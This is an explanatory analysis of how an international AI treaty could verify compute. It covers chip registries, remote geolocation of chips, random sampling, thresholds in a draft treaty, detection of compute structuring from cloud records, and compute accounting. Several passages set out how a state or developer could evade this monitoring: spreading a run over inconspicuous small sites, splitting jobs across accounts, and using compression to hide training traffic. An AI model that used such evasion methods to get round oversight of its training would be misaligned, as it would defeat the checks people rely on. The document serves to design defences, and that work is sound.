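Their example is a run that needs 100,000 H100s, split among 20 sites of 5,000 chips. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts when they wrote. Better chips would make the sites even less conspicuous, because at the rate of improvement they cite, 1.6-fold a year, each site would need only about 2.3 megawatts for the same computing power two years later. They note that US naval reactors produce tens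 to low hundreds of megawatts each, so a state might not need the public grid.

They assume for illustration that spreading the run would cost 30% more, which they think a determined state could easily afford. Under Epoch AI's higher estimate of the penalty for spreading the run, the state would need about 40 sites and 200,000 chips to match an ordinary run on 100,000. The additional sites and chips would give inspectors more chances to find something, but each site would draw only 6 megawatts, far below the 100 megawatts at which satellite monitoring starts to be more complete.

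Scher and Thiergart add that a search for data centres would cover too many sites. If a treaty required states to declare every site above 5 megawatts, the list would include government networks that no state wants foreign inspectors to enter. They also cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen with the construction boom since then, but inspectors would still have to look for AI chips at any site, so Scher and Thiergart propose starting with the chips.

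By one cited count, fewer than 20 factories make the processors for AI chips, so it would be practical for inspectors to record each chip as it leaves. A state could then hide 5,000 chips in an ordinary building only if it had obtained them without inspectors noticing.

Scher and Thiergart still recommend watching data centre construction. They think focusing on data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where authorities can enter buildings and companies are less able to hide. They prefer to focus on chips when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive others. Rahman's modelling study also favours registries over thresholds on cluster size alone.

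### How a chip registry would work

A chip registry records where each AI chip is and who holds it. Scher and Thiergart describe a process that starts by locating every chip at one point in time. States declare their chips, and inspectors count them on site or monitor the factories. After that, the registry must record every chip movement.

Security cameras and repeated visits could verify a chip's location with existing technology. Another option is to verify it remotely. Several servers in known places send the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the servers measure how long the reply takes. At the speed of light in fibre, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. Anyone who extracts the key can send replies from somewhere else, so this method needs better protection against tampering than current chips have.

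Inspectors could check a random sample of registered chips on each visit instead of every chip. A sample of 300 would give them a 95% chance of noticing a diversion of 1% of the stock (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95), and the sample would not have to grow with the registry. The owner must not be able to predict which chips the inspectors will ask for, and each chip needs an identity that is hard to copy so that the owner cannot substitute another.

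A registry also needs a definition of an AI chip, and makers can design chips that fall outside it. Scher and Thiergart adopt the revised export criteria for simplicity, but the H20 stayed below the main performance limit in those criteria. They also warn that a state might pool consumer graphics cards, and that registering these cards would have serious consequences for privacy. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice an attempt to gather enough cards.

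### Why some proposals cover very small clusters

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would require states to register any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and move it to a monitored site. At 16-bit speed, that threshold is about 1/6,000 of the one for clusters in Executive Order 14110.

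The draft would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP. With the utilization assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need almost six years to reach that total, so a single unregistered set would pose little danger. Such a set could also join a larger run as a DiLoCo node, but its 1.28 terabytes of memory could hold a model of only about 100 billion parameters, if it stored nothing else. To train a larger model, a cheating state would have to split it across slow links or use larger nodes that it should have registered.

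Of the internet runs described earlier, INTELLECT-1 used nodes of eight H100s, each of which would have been below the draft's threshold on its own. Covenant-72B's nodes had at least eight B200s, or about 20 H100-equivalents, and would have been above it. The draft also counts separate chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, so it would have covered both runs as a whole. This rule closes a legal gap, but it doesn't help inspectors find a group of eight chips in an office.

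Progress in training methods is another reason for a low threshold. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take fewer than 4,000 in three years. This matters for a treaty that aims to keep certain capabilities out of reach, but much less for an observer looking for frontier training, because what counts as a frontier run grows with the largest runs of the day.

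A low threshold makes the registry much larger. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, and thousands of universities, hospitals and companies may own that many. Inspectors would spend much of their time on owners who could never train a frontier model.

### What other proposals ask of each kind of evidence

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that training across many sites will work with minimal losses. They conclude that an agreement must cover small data centres as well as large ones. Inspectors could then no longer ignore a site because its cluster is small.

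They still see a role for outside evidence, since states can use satellites and intelligence to follow the broad outline of one another's investment in computing and power. But they argue that these methods cannot reliably show what another state's computers are doing. Their proposal for checking this depends on states cooperating to install verification hardware for the chips in data centres and to set up a jointly checked facility that can examine computations without exposing secrets. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort.

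Baker and colleagues propose a scheme that depends mainly on access to sites and focuses on AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. The number of chips helps decide which activities the scheme covers, while security features in the chips and separate monitoring devices check what the chips do. The monitoring devices on the network measure the traffic through the links rather than the capacity the operator has installed.

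### Records held by cloud providers

A developer who rents chips could stay under a threshold by dividing one run among several accounts or cloud companies. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid having it reported. They argue that the cloud companies' records could reveal it.

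In the first of their method's two stages, each provider compares a customer's job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between nodes. The provider classifies the job as training if it exceeds all three thresholds and as potential training if it exceeds one or two. A job that exceeds none passes. For a law with a limit of 1e26 operations, they suggest a first-stage threshold of 1e24 to catch the parts of a divided run.

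In the second stage, a program combines each customer's suspicious jobs. It groups jobs that run one after another, since each could continue training the model saved by the last, and simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the total compute exceeds the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough to complete a frontier run within a few years, the customer is due for an inspection.

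Seferis and Fist argue that a customer cannot defeat the first stage with disguises, which can only add activity. Fake internet traffic may make a training job look like a chatbot, but it cannot reduce the operations or bandwidth that the job needs. Low-communication training can reduce the bandwidth, but a large job would still exceed the threshold for total operations.

This makes the filter very sensitive but produces many false alarms. Compute is counted at the chips' theoretical maximum, so about 116 H100s reach the 1e24 threshold in 100 days. Every company that runs a moderately large chatbot would come under suspicion, and one with 11,600 H100s would reach 1e26 in the second stage without training anything. Seferis and Fist accept the false alarms because they expect few customers at that scale and consider a missed run much worse than an unnecessary inspection. They argue for the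 method but do not report testing it on real cloud records.

The method also depends on cooperation. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that these providers verify their customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. Providers already collect most of the technical data, but only part of this reporting exists. If a customer rented through several shell companies, the program would add up the jobs correctly only if the providers knew that the same customer controlled those companies. An owner that trains on its own chips has no cloud provider to report it. A state that controls the providers could also order them to withhold the records.

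Seferis and Fist say the method fails when the separate training jobs exchange almost no data. They considered that unlikely at frontier scale, partly because the distributed runs they reviewed trained models with at most about a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since raised that to 72 billion. With its compression, a node training a model the size of the largest Llama 3 would send about 11 gigabytes every 30 steps, or 62 MB/s if each step took six seconds. By Cankaya's figures, 5,000 chips serving text would send customers about 1.9 GB/s, or 30 times as much. A provider could no longer recognise the training by the volume of outgoing data, though the regular timing and heavy incoming traffic might still reveal it.

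### Missing chips and unknown uses

Checking a random sample of registered chips can reveal that some are missing, but not that others were never registered, so chip records depend on a complete first inventory. An actor might need 240,000 chips for a training run spread over 100 sites. That would be 1.2% of Epoch AI's estimate of worldwide sales by the end of 2025, far less than the estimate's margin of error. To rule out a hidden stock of that size, inspectors would need an inventory far more accurate than any estimate from public sales data.

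Factory records could help inspectors count new chips. For chips already sold, inspectors would have to trace resales, smuggling and breakages back through several owners. The two-year gap in the IAEA's monitoring of Iranian centrifuge production shows how quickly a count can become unreliable once inspectors lose access.

Even a perfect registry would not show what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting to address this. The owner logs what each chip has done, and inspectors verify parts of the log, for example by rerunning some of the declared work on computers both sides trust. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

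An owner of 100,000 H100s has 240 million chip-hours available over 100 days. A run of 1e26 FLOP at 35% utilization takes about 79 million, so the owner would have to account for at least two thirds of those chip-hours to show that no such run took place. If inspectors allowed for 50% utilization, the run would take 56 million chip-hours and the owner would have to account for 77%.

Inspectors have to account for a larger share of chip-hours as the number of chips grows. A country with 10 million H100s has 24 billion chip-hours in 100 days, and the same run would use 0.33% of them. If inspectors verified 99% of that country's computing, the remaining 1% would be enough for three such runs.
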